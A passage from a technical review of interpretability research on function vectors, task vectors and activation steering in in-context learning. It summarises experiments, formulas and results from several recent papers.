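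The concept vector is the sum of the outputs of the highest-scoring heads. These heads were in similar layers to the FV heads but were mostly different. The two top-five lists had no head in common in any model, and the top-20 lists shared at most four. In the smaller Llama, the top-100 lists shared 28 heads, when about ten would be expected by chance. The two properties are therefore related, even though different heads score highest on each.

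Concept vectors clustered by concept across formats, although they kept some information about the type of question. The clustering is partly a result of the method, since the researchers chose the heads for this property. It also doesn't show that the model uses these heads, just as a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects.

### Steering within and across formats

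To compare the vectors' effects, the researchers used ambiguous prompts with three examples of one concept and two of English-to-French translation. Models tend to continue these prompts by translating. The researchers added a vector for the non-translation concept at the last token and measured how much the probability of that concept's answer rose. They multiplied the vectors by 10 or 15, strengths they had chosen using antonym prompts.

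The table shows the largest changes in probability from steering, in percentage points, for the query "salty" in the larger Llama. Before steering, the model assigned 49% probability to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet".

| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
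| Multiple-choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" begin French words for "sweet", and an opening bracket starts the answers in the multiple-choice prompts. The function vector therefore conveyed both "antonym" and how its source prompts expressed the answer.

This is a single query, but the wider results follow the same pattern. Function vectors usually had a larger effect when the source and target formats matched, and often lost that effect when they came from multiple-choice prompts. Concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects. In the larger models, function vectors from Spanish prompts raised the probability of French answers almost as much as those from French prompts did, which suggests they carry a general signal for a foreign language. On Spanish prompts that mixed antonyms with translation into English, concept vectors from English prompts pushed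 the model towards the Spanish antonym, such as "muerto" for "vivo".

But concept vectors had almost no effect when the prompt contained no demonstrations, so they could strengthen a task that was already present but not introduce one. The concept vector is closer to an abstract representation of the task, but only the function vector's heads have clear evidence that few-shot performance depends on them. Opielka and colleagues suggest that the concept heads may detect a task that the FV heads then execute, or may belong to a backup circuit, but they tested neither idea.

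### Why a vector can still transfer

These results are compatible with the success of function vectors in the other open-ended templates that Todd and colleagues tried, because a vector can have the right effect in a format that would never have produced it.

Opielka and colleagues demonstrated this in the larger Llama by patching across formats. They averaged a head's output over intact prompts in one format and inserted that average into prompts in another format whose demonstrations no longer showed the relation. The table gives the largest effect of any single head on the probability of the right answer.

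| Source of the output | Inserted into | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended French | Open-ended English | 0.41 |
| Multiple-choice | Open-ended English | 0.23 |
| Open-ended English | Open-ended French | 0.22 |
| Multiple-choice | Open-ended French | 0.12 |
| Open-ended English | Multiple-choice | 0.02 |
| Open-ended French | Multiple-choice | 0.01 |

A head's output on multiple-choice prompts can thus help a great deal with an open-ended question, even though the vectors from the two formats are nearly at right angles. Either the later layers respond similarly to two quite different vectors, or they respond to a small component the vectors share. Transfer from open-ended to multiple-choice prompts hardly worked, perhaps because a multiple-choice answer also requires the model to compare the options and find the right letter.

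Patching across formats identified mostly the same FV heads as before, and none of the top five concept heads. Patching within one format therefore doesn't fully explain why concept heads showed no causal effect.

### Tasks that run in both directions

There is also a theoretical argument that one vector can't be enough for every task. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* proposes that an inserted vector works like a single demonstration that blends the real ones. Let the input and output of that demonstration be $x_v$ and $y_v$. In the linear-attention model of in-context learning by gradient descent, the prediction for a query $x$ after one step is then proportional to

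$$y_v\,(x_v \cdot x) = W x, \qquad W = y_v x_v^\top$$

The matrix $W$ has rank one, which means that its output is a multiple of $y_v$ whatever the query.

Now consider a task that runs in both directions, such as changing the case of a letter, so that "a" becomes "A" and "B" becomes "b". For a pair $x$ and $y$, the matrix must satisfy both $y = Wx$ and $x = Wy$. Both $x$ and $y$ are then multiples of $y_v$, so $y = kx$ for some number $k$. It follows that

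$$x = Wy = k\,Wx = k\,y = k^2 x$$

and $k$ must be 1 or −1. A rank-one matrix can therefore copy its input or reverse its sign, but it can't do any other two-way task.

The researchers tested this prediction in LLaMA 7B with ten demonstrations per prompt. Each cell lists accuracy with demonstrations first, then accuracy with the vector alone.

| Task | Forward | Reverse | Both directions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
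| Lower case to upper case | 100% / 91% | 100% / 99% | 100% / 55% |
| English to French | 83% / 84% | 82% / 70% | 54% / 35% |
| Verb to "-ing" form | 99% / 95% | 100% / 97% | 80% / 41% |
| Present to past tense | 98% / 91% | 99% / 96% | 52% / 33% |
| Singular to plural | 88% / 78% | 94% / 89% | 76% / 51% |

Changing case is the clearest example, because the model makes no errors on the mixed task with demonstrations. With the vector, it usually gives the right letter but gets the case wrong nearly half the time. For translation and past tenses, the model also does poorly with mixed demonstrations, so less of the failure is specific to the vector. The theory predicts that the vector should do well at copying, and also at antonyms if opposites count as a change of sign. It did, scoring 98% at copying and 73% at antonyms, against 83% for antonyms with demonstrations.

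The linear model can't fully explain the failure. Its rank-one matrix would map "a" and "b" to multiples of the same vector, so it could not even turn them into "A" and "B". Yet the task vector does this with 91% accuracy. The later layers evidently supply most of the mapping, using knowledge stored in the weights, and the theory leaves this out.

Another possible explanation is the dummy query that Hendel and colleagues use for extraction. In a mixed prompt, the model may already have selected the direction that suits the dummy query, and would then apply it to every real query. This would also explain the exceptions, because copying and antonyms need the same instruction in both directions.

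In a related experiment, the researchers gave LLaMA 13B a few demonstrations and inserted a different vector at every arrow in the prompt, instead of one at the last arrow. With four demonstrations, this raised accuracy on two-way tasks only slightly, to 72.5%, compared with 70.4% with one vector and 67.2% with none. *One Task Vector is not Enough* (Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina, 2026) also concludes that knowledge of a task can be distributed over several vectors.

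### A subspace for a family of tasks

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, propose that a model places related tasks in a small shared subspace of its activations, and that demonstrations determine where in that subspace the current task lies. They start from linear regression with $d$ weights $w$. If all tasks in a family vary in only $r$ directions, then

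$$w = U\beta, \qquad y = w \cdot x = \beta \cdot (U^\top x)$$

where the columns of $U$ are the shared directions and $\beta$ has only $r$ numbers. A learner that knows $U$ needs to estimate just those $r$ numbers from the demonstrations. Tang and colleagues show that even a standard regression method that doesn't know $U$ has an error with two parts. One depends on $r$, and the other comes from chance correlations with the irrelevant directions.

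They looked for such a subspace in Llama-3-8B, using 34 factual relations such as country and capital, with 12 demonstrations per prompt. At layer 30 of 32, they found the directions in the residual stream at the query that vary most closely with the targets. Between 68 and 73 of the 4,096 directions accounted for 98% of this shared variation. They then ran each query with intact and with corrupted demonstrations, and replaced only the part of the corrupted run's activation that lies in the subspace:

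$$\tilde r = r_{\text{corrupt}} + P\,(r_{\text{intact}} - r_{\text{corrupt}})$$

where $P$ keeps the part of a vector that lies in the subspace.

Accuracy was 40.0% with corrupted demonstrations and 66.0% with intact ones. Replacing the whole activation raised accuracy from 40.0% to 65.5%. Replacing only the part in a 73-dimensional subspace raised it to 60.5%, which is 78.8% of the possible improvement, while replacing the other 4,023 dimensions had no effect. Inserting the subspace part from a prompt for a different relation switched the model to that relation in 58.8% of cases, compared with 2.3% for a random subspace of the same size and 3.3% for one from an unrelated task.

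The information that matters at layer 30 is clearly concentrated in a few directions, but it is less clear that this information represents the task. The intact and corrupted runs share the same query, and by layer 30 the model has nearly finished computing its answer, so the patch may be transferring the answer "Paris" rather than the task "give the capital". Also, if each relation had one fixed vector, 34 relations would span at most 34 directions, but the subspace has about twice as many. It therefore probably includes information that varies between queries within a relation. Todd and colleagues and Hendel and colleagues largely avoid this problem because they average over many queries or use a dummy query.

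A shared subspace would be compatible with the single-vector account, because each task could have one vector and all the vectors could lie in the same small subspace.

### Finding what a negation applies to

Most tests of function vectors use single words. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) tests two negation tasks on sentences from reviews. One is to find the negating word, which in their data is always "not", "no" or "n't". The other is to identify its scope, the part of the sentence that it affects. In "I do not call customer service often", the scope is "call customer service often". The model had to copy out the scope, put brackets around it in the sentence or give only its last word. The test sentences combined words differently from the sentences in the demonstrations.

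The researchers extracted function vectors and task vectors from prompts with ten demonstrations, in GPT-J and Qwen3-4B. They then tested the vectors in prompts without demonstrations, using only queries that the model had answered correctly with demonstrations. Accuracy at finding the negating word was about 90% in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B. Accuracy at finding the scope of the negation ranged from 0% to about 50%, depending on the model, the vector and the form of the answer. Task vectors generally did better than function vectors on scope.

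Long answers could explain some of the difference, since one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong. But the vectors also did badly when the answer was only the last word of the scope. Even with demonstrations, the models got only 24.5% (GPT-J) and 32.6% (Qwen) right on this version, below the 56.9% of a simple baseline. A model that hasn't learned a task from its demonstrations can't form a good vector for it.

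There were only three possible negating words, so a vector that simply made "not" more likely would often be right. The good result is therefore only limited evidence that extracted vectors capture negation. The study provides stronger evidence that they do poorly on scope.

### Relations between objects in images

*Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (Fu, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to models that process images as well as text. The researchers gave OpenFlamingo-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B an image and the name of one object in it. The models had to infer a relation, such as "above" or "left of", from four example images and then name the object that stood in that relation to the given one. As in text models, the researchers found heads with a large causal effect in the intermediate layers. For each relation, they added up the average outputs of the top ten heads.

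The extracted vectors worked only modestly. On artificial images with objects that had not appeared during extraction, Qwen's accuracy was 23.3% with the vector and no demonstrations, and 21.3% with four demonstrations and no vector. Each image contains five objects besides the one in the question, so naming one of those five at random would give 20%. The task is difficult for these models, and the vector can't produce an ability that the demonstrations don't bring out.

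The researchers then trained the vectors on 1,000 images with known answers while keeping the models' weights fixed. Qwen's accuracy on the new objects rose to 72.2%, while OpenFlamingo's rose only from 11% to 13.6%. Qwen could evidently recognise these relations, and one trained vector at one layer was enough to make it do so, even though neither the demonstrations nor the extracted vector had been enough.

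Combining vectors also worked to some extent. For diagonal relations such as "above left", which had no vector of their own, Fu and colleagues used a weighted sum of the vectors for "above", "below", "left of" and "right of". They set the weights from one example pair, favoring vectors that made the example's answer more probable. Qwen's accuracy was 45.1% with the combined vector and 28.7% with four demonstrations. Function vectors are therefore not limited to text, though the evidence covers only small models and a narrow set of relations.

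### Replacing demonstrations with two vectors

In *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos*, Ding, Shi and Zhang (2026) train two vectors for each task and add them to the token vectors at the start of the network. They add a readout vector to the last token of the prompt and to the tokens that introduce the answer, and a context vector to most other tokens. They train both vectors on labelled examples, with and without demonstrations in the prompt, and leave the model's weights unchanged.

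Their argument for two vectors is that different tokens need different changes. Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the directions in which the loss changes fastest at two tokens. For a small update of fixed total size, the largest reduction in loss is proportional to

$$\frac{\lVert g_A + g_B \rVert}{\sqrt{2}} \;\text{ with one shared vector,} \qquad \sqrt{\lVert g_A \rVert^2 + \lVert g_B \rVert^2} \;\text{ with two}$$

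If the two directions are identical, the shared vector and the separate vectors give the same value. If the directions are at right angles and both have length 1, the shared vector gives 1 and the separate vectors give 1.41. In the five text models that Ding and colleagues tested, the directions for the two groups of tokens were nearly at right angles on every task, with cosines between −0.15 and 0.20.

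The tests used the 18 tasks of Hendel and colleagues, in GPT-J, LLaMA 7B and three Pythia models.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 12.5% |
| Function vector | 48.2% |
| One demonstration | 64.3% |
| Task vector (whole residual stream) | 75.8% |
| Five demonstrations | 86.8% |
| Fifteen demonstrations | 90.8% |
| Two trained vectors | 91.5% |

Two vectors also did much better than one trained vector shared by all the tokens. The advantage was 43.7 percentage points in the third of cases where the two directions agreed least, and 27.5 points in the third where they agreed most.

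The comparison does not show that a task needs two vectors in the middle of the network, because its single vector had to serve every token from the first layer. That is very different from adding one vector at the last token after the model has read the query. The vectors were also trained on up to 256 labelled examples per task.

The two vectors do seem to have different functions. In a test using questions about images, the right answer often ranked first among the task's possible answers before any vector was added, but the model almost never produced it. The context vector improved the ranking without changing the output much, while the readout vector made the model give an answer. This resembles the difference between task-learning and task-recognition heads.

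### Where the single-vector account holds

The best defence of the function vector account is that the vector only has to cause later layers to perform the right operation. It may work like a function reference, as Todd and colleagues suggest, rather than a complete and abstract description of the task. Its form could then depend on the format of the prompt, and later layers could supply the details.

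On this view, a vector that performs badly may only show that the extraction was poor. The results with images support this, since training made Qwen's single vectors far more effective. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (Yang et al., 2026) also reports that trained vectors were more accurate than extracted ones in text models. Trained vectors can work at any layer, including the late ones where function vectors lose their effect. According to the paper, the network rotates a vector from an early layer towards directions that favour the relevant labels, but mostly rescales one from a late layer. A late vector would then need to favour those labels from the start, which training can achieve but extraction often may not.

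Trained vectors show what a model can respond to, but not what it computes from demonstrations. Han et al. provide evidence about this computation in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*. They found that the quality of a model's internal encoding of a task predicts its in-context performance in versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 with 2 to 70 billion weights. But *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that task vectors remained noisy in small transformers trained from scratch on artificial tasks, and it proposes a training method to strengthen them.

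The claim that a function vector represents the task itself holds best when the model already knows the operation, the same operation applies to every query, and the answer is short. Copying, antonyms, national capitals, one-way translation and most changes of word form meet these conditions. In the LLaMA 7B tests, the extracted vector came within ten percentage points of real demonstrations on every forward task, including translation from English into three languages.

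## Whether changes in the task vector explain the learning curve

Researchers usually extract task vectors from prompts with a fixed number of demonstrations, such as the ten that Todd and colleagues used. Those who study learning curves vary that number but mostly don't examine the model's activations. If the task vector produces the learning curve, it should change as demonstrations are added to the prompt, and those changes should explain the improvement in the model's answers.

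### Demonstrations and steering in one formula

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (November 2025, revised March 2026), compare demonstrations with steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They suppose that the model weighs a target behaviour against its usual one. If $p$ is the probability of the target behaviour, its log odds are

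$$\ln \frac{p}{1-p} = b + a\,m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

The prior term $b$ is negative when the model initially disfavours the behaviour. The steering term is the strength $m$ of the added vector times a constant $a$. The last term is the evidence from $N$ demonstrations. Its weight is set by $\gamma$, and its growth is slowed by $\alpha$, which is between 0 and 1.

If every demonstration favoured the target behaviour equally, Bayes' rule would make the evidence grow in proportion to $N$. Bigelow and colleagues assume that later demonstrations count for less, because earlier studies had found that loss falls as a power law. If the $n$-th demonstration contributes $A n^{-\alpha}$, the total is

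$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} A\,n^{-\alpha} \approx \frac{A}{1-\alpha}\, N^{1-\alpha}$$

so $\gamma = A/(1-\alpha)$.

The steering term follows from the assumption that a behaviour corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Suppose that the log odds depend on the activation $v$ as $w \cdot v + c$. Adding $m$ times a steering vector $d$ gives

$$w \cdot (v + m d) + c = (w \cdot v + c) + m\,(w \cdot d)$$

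The log odds therefore rise by the same amount for every prompt, and $a = w \cdot d$. Bigelow and colleagues interpret this as a change in the model's prior. But in the formula, steering only adds a constant, so a good fit doesn't show that the model stores a prior that the vector changes.

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-(b + a m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha})\right)}$$

which is an S-shaped curve in $N^{1-\alpha}$. The behaviour tips when the log odds are zero and $p$ is 0.5. For a negative $b + am$, this happens at

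$$N^* = \left( -\frac{b + a m}{\gamma} \right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Suppose $b = -6$, $\gamma = 1$ and $1-\alpha = 0.5$. Without steering, the behaviour tips after $6^2 = 36$ demonstrations. Steering that contributes +2 reduces this to $4^2 = 16$.

| Demonstrations | Log odds without steering | Probability without steering | Probability with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 4 | −4 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
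| 16 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 36 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.998 |

The effects of steering and demonstrations add in log odds, but not in probability. The same steering raises the probability by 0.38 after 16 demonstrations, but by less than 0.02 after none or after 100. Steering also doesn't replace a fixed number of demonstrations. The first +2 replaces 20, and another +2 would replace only 12 more.

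### How well the formula predicts behaviour

The main tests used the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B and five sets of persona questions, one for each personality. Each question asked whether the model would say a given statement, and the demonstrations answered yes or no as that personality would. The personalities had antisocial traits or bleak views of life that a model's later training normally suppresses, so their priors were low. The answer that fit the personality was "Yes" for half of the questions and "No" for the other half, so a vector that just favoured one word would not have worked.

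The researchers tested prompts with up to 128 demonstrations at 29 steering strengths, averaging the results over 100 random prompts for each combination. They fitted the formula's four parameters, $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$, to the resulting 725 averages for each set of questions. To test the formula, they repeatedly left out two or three neighbouring steering strengths, fitted it to the remaining data and predicted the missing results.

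| Test | Correlation with held-out results |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, persona questions | 0.98 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, persona questions | 0.98 |
| Gemma-2-9B, persona questions | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, persona questions | 0.98 |
| Sentiment labels with swapped meanings | 0.96 |
| Traits with a higher prior, such as an interest in science | 0.87 |

In the sentiment test, the model had to label financial sentences "positive", "neutral" or "negative" after the researchers rotated the meanings of the three labels. It needed many more demonstrations than on the persona questions, where the 70-billion-weight Llama adopted the personas after only a few. The predicted tipping points were close to the observed ones, with a correlation of 0.97 in Llama-3.1-8B.

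These are good results for a formula with four adjustable numbers, but the test is easier than the correlations suggest. Most of the held-out steering strengths lie between others included in the fit, and every fit used results from the full range of demonstration counts, so the correlations don't show that the formula could predict behaviour at 128 demonstrations from results for the first 16. Many of the averages are also close to 1, where any S-shaped curve that rises in roughly the right place will fit them well.

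The formula also fails when steering is too strong. Beyond a limit that differs between sets of questions, the model does no better than chance, even after many demonstrations. In some other models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

### Why the fit does not identify a mechanism

Bigelow and colleagues estimate $\alpha$ from the data and do not derive it from anything the model computes. Their argument for the form $N^{1-\alpha}$ is also not fully consistent. It assumes that loss falls as a power law, but the finished formula implies something else. Once the behaviour has tipped, the loss is approximately

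$$-\ln p \approx \exp\left(-(b + a m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha})\right)$$

which eventually falls faster than any power law. In the example without steering, the loss is 0.69 after 36 demonstrations and 0.002 after 144. The assumed power law, with $\alpha = 0.5$, would only halve it. The evidence term is therefore best treated as a convenient description of how learning slows down.

Averaging over prompts could produce such a slowdown, and Bigelow and colleagues note that their formula fits averages better than individual results. Attention could also contribute, because a head's attention weights must sum to one. Suppose that every demonstration receives the same amount of attention and that the rest of the prompt receives as much as 16 demonstrations do. The demonstrations' share is then $N/(N+16)$, or 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 after 4, 16 and 64 demonstrations. A square-root law with the same value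 at 16 gives 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Noisy data over this range might fit either formula, although the attention share levels off and the square root does not.

The steering vectors are also not function vectors. Each is the difference between two averages of the residual stream at the final token, one from examples of the target behaviour and one from examples of its opposite. The researchers added it at a single layer (layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B). The experiment shows that steering and demonstrations combine in a simple way, but not that demonstrations move the activations in the direction of the steering vector.

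An exploratory test gives some reason to doubt that changes in the task vector explain the learning curve. Bigelow and colleagues recalculated the steering vector for one persona from prompts that already contained demonstrations. The vector's direction changed abruptly after the first added example. At equal length, the new vectors had a weaker effect than the original, and the researchers could not explain why. The result is hard to interpret because subtracting one average from the other may cancel whatever the demonstrations add to both. Still, it does not support the idea that demonstrations simply strengthen one fixed vector.

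### A circuit that averages its evidence

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) traces how evidence enters a task vector in networks small enough to analyse part by part. Each network has two layers, with one attention head and one MLP per layer. It learns to predict sequences from $K$ Markov chains, which are random processes whose next state depends only on the current one. All the chains have the same ten states, but each has its own probabilities for moving between them. Each sequence comes from one chain, so each pair of neighbouring states works like a demonstration.

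A network can predict the next state in two main ways. It can store the $K$ tables in its weights and use the sequence to recognise which chain it is seeing. Or it can ignore the stored tables and estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself. If the current state is $\mu$, the best general estimate for the next state $\tau$ is

$$\frac{m_{\tau\mu} + 1}{m_\mu + 10}$$

where $m_\mu$ is the number of times that $\mu$ has already been followed by another state, and $m_{\tau\mu}$ is the number of times that this next state was $\tau$. For example, if $\tau$ came next in 8 of 20 cases, the estimate is 9/30, or 0.3.

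Both methods are Bayesian, but the first has a prior over $K$ known chains and the second has a prior over all possible chains. Choosing among 64 known chains takes only six bits of information, whereas learning an unknown chain requires estimating 90 independent probabilities. As with other Bayesian learners, the excess loss should eventually fall exponentially for the first method and only as $1/n$ for the second.

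To find the circuits, Gibson and colleagues applied mean ablation to one connection at a time. The general method uses an induction circuit, which here averages what followed all earlier occurrences of the current state. Recognition uses a different circuit:

1. The first attention head brings in the previous state.
2. The first MLP turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector, $\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i)$.
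3. The second attention head averages these vectors over the whole sequence.
4. The second MLP combines the average with the current state to predict the next one.

The average is the task vector:

$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i)$$

The MLP in the second step is essential because, if $\lambda$ were linear, the average would depend only on how often each state occurs, not on which state follows which.

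In a network trained on 128 chains, the researchers ran a sequence from chain A and saved the second head's output at every position. They then ran a sequence from chain B, replacing the head's outputs with the saved ones. The network predicted from the current state in the B sequence but used chain A's probabilities. Because the comparison covered all positions, including early ones where several chains were still plausible, it is good evidence that the vector carries the network's changing estimate of the chain and that later predictions depend on it.

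A vector that passes this test could contain either the posterior over the stored chains or a summary of the observed pairs. To tell which, Gibson and colleagues trained simple decoders to recover each kind of information. For comparison, they built vectors optimised for one kind and measured how much these revealed about the other. When $K$ was not too large for the size of the network, the real task vectors revealed more about the chain's identity than vectors optimised for pair statistics did. The real vectors never revealed more about pair statistics than vectors optimised for identity did. This supports the view that task vectors encode the posterior, though only for smaller numbers of chains.

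The formula for $\varphi_n$ also suggests how such a vector can improve without getting longer. Because it is an average, its expected value stays roughly the same as the sequence grows, while its random variation shrinks. If the pairs are approximately independent, its covariance is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\varphi_n) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\lambda)$$

Suppose one component of the vector is positive on average for chain A and negative for chain B. On a sequence from A, each pair contributes 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The average over pairs has the wrong sign about 34% of the time after 4 pairs, 16% after 25 and 2% after 100, while the component's expected value stays at 0.2. The learning curve can therefore come from the vector becoming more precise, whereas the steering term in the belief model represents a larger push in one direction.

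### How the number of training tasks matters

In these networks, the number of chains in the training data determines which circuit forms. Networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains learned to recognise those chains and did badly on new ones. Networks trained on more chains first learned the general method, but recognition could take over if training continued long enough, because it predicts the training chains better. Gibson and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that this no longer happens above about 7,000 chains.

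Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, explain how a threshold like the lower one can arise. They trained a one-layer transformer on $K$ items, each with one of two labels. Each prompt contains 100 labelled items and then repeats one of them without its label. As in Reddy's earlier experiments, the network can either memorise the labels or look up the answer in the prompt. When it memorises, it ignores the labelled items in the prompt, unlike the recognition circuit, which uses the prompt to choose among stored chains.

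The network switched sharply from memorising to looking up at around 10,000 items, although Nguyen and Reddy found that it could have memorised more. Which solution it relied on depended on whether it finished memorising before lookup formed, because whichever happened first removed most of the error that drives learning of the other.

The time needed to learn lookup grows in proportion to the number of items in the prompt, $N$, because the right one is harder to single out. The time needed to memorise the labels grew as about $K^{0.7}$. The threshold $K^*$ is where the two times are equal, so

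$$(K^*)^{0.7} \propto N, \qquad K^* \propto N^{1/0.7} \approx N^{1.43}$$

Doubling the prompt's length should thus raise the threshold by a factor of about 2.7. Nguyen and Reddy measured an exponent of 1.41. Near the threshold, networks that differed only in their random starting weights either learned lookup fairly quickly or did not learn it at all, as expected from a race.

Gibson and colleagues found that their lower threshold also depends on learning speed. It doubled when they slowed the learning of the previous-state attention that the induction circuit needs, and rose about tenfold when they made memorisation easier by telling the network which chain it was seeing. They attribute the upper threshold to limited capacity, especially the second MLP's ability to turn a task vector into the right probabilities. In a simplified version of the recognition circuit, removing one hidden layer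 from this MLP lowered the upper threshold tenfold.

A task vector can carry an estimate of a new task as well as a posterior over stored ones, so finding one does not always mean that the network is choosing among stored tasks. When the simplified circuit had a vector of at least about 100 numbers, enough for a full ten-by-ten table, and was trained on very many chains, it matched the best general method without an induction head. These thresholds apply to small networks with artificial data, and Nguyen and Reddy caution that memorising and generalising may not be clearly distinct in larger models or more natural tasks.

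### Vectors from large models as the prompt gets longer

In large language models, task vectors become more effective as the prompt gains demonstrations. But the evidence that a vector encodes a posterior, and that this posterior determines the predictions, comes only from the small Markov-chain networks.

In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) measured how the task vector changes as demonstrations are added, using versions of Gemma 3 with 4 to 27 billion weights. They extracted task vectors by Hendel and colleagues' method from prompts with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 demonstrations, and inserted each vector into prompts with no demonstrations. On 12 of 14 simple tasks, vectors from prompts with more demonstrations produced higher accuracy. The ratio of this accuracy to the accuracy with the demonstrations in the prompt stayed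 fairly stable, so accuracy with the vector rose roughly in proportion to the learning curve. The main findings also held in Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion weights.

With more demonstrations, the vectors in the Gemma models generally varied less between prompts and tended to get shorter. This is more consistent with an average that becomes more precise than with a signal that keeps growing. But the pattern differed between tasks, and in some Qwen3 models both the variation and the length increased. The length of the whole residual stream is also a poor measure of how strong a task signal is, because the stream contains much else.

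Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *From Compression to Expansion*, use a measure that takes account of the distance between tasks. For two tasks $t$ and $t'$, it is

$$\frac{\mathrm{var}_t + \mathrm{var}_{t'}}{2\,\lVert \bar h_t - \bar h_{t'} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar h_t$ is the average vector for a task and $\mathrm{var}_t$ is the average squared distance of individual vectors from it. A low value means that vectors for the same task lie close together compared with the distance between tasks. The value reached its minimum in the middle layers, where task vectors also worked best, and it was lower with more demonstrations.

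Jiang and colleagues attribute the improvement to two changes. If $h$ is the vector from one prompt with $n$ demonstrations, $\bar h_n$ is the average over such prompts and $\bar h_\infty$ is the value that this average approaches, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h_\infty \rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h_n \rVert^2 + \lVert \bar h_n - \bar h_\infty \rVert^2$$

The first term on the right is the variation between prompts, which also shrinks in the Markov-chain circuit. The second is how far the average vector still has to move, so it allows for a systematic shift like the one in the belief model. Their theoretical analysis suggests that attention reduces both terms. Real task vectors may therefore vary less between prompts while also moving in a consistent direction.

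The model seems to assemble a usable task vector each time it has to answer, from information that it keeps elsewhere, rather than keep the vector as a running total throughout the prompt. Li and colleagues found that a simple decoder could identify the task almost perfectly from the tokens that mark questions and answers. But on most tasks, only the activation at the colon just before an answer could make the model perform the task in a new prompt.

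These results still don't show that the vector causes the learning curve, because inserting a vector into a prompt without demonstrations only shows what the vector can do alone. A more direct test would keep 32 demonstrations in the prompt but replace the vector with one from a two-demonstration prompt. If accuracy fell to its two-demonstration level, most of the later improvement would have to depend on changes in the vector. Li and colleagues also measured accuracy at only seven prompt lengths, which is little evidence for judging whether the improvement follows a power law.

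The two exceptions among Li and colleagues' 14 tasks show that learning can continue without a better vector. Both involve counting, such as finding how many of three words are colours. The Gemma models became much more accurate at these tasks with more demonstrations, but even vectors from 32-demonstration prompts recovered less than half of that accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to track intermediate results. They suggest that the model may not store these results at a single token, or that a single inserted vector may not be able to restart the process.
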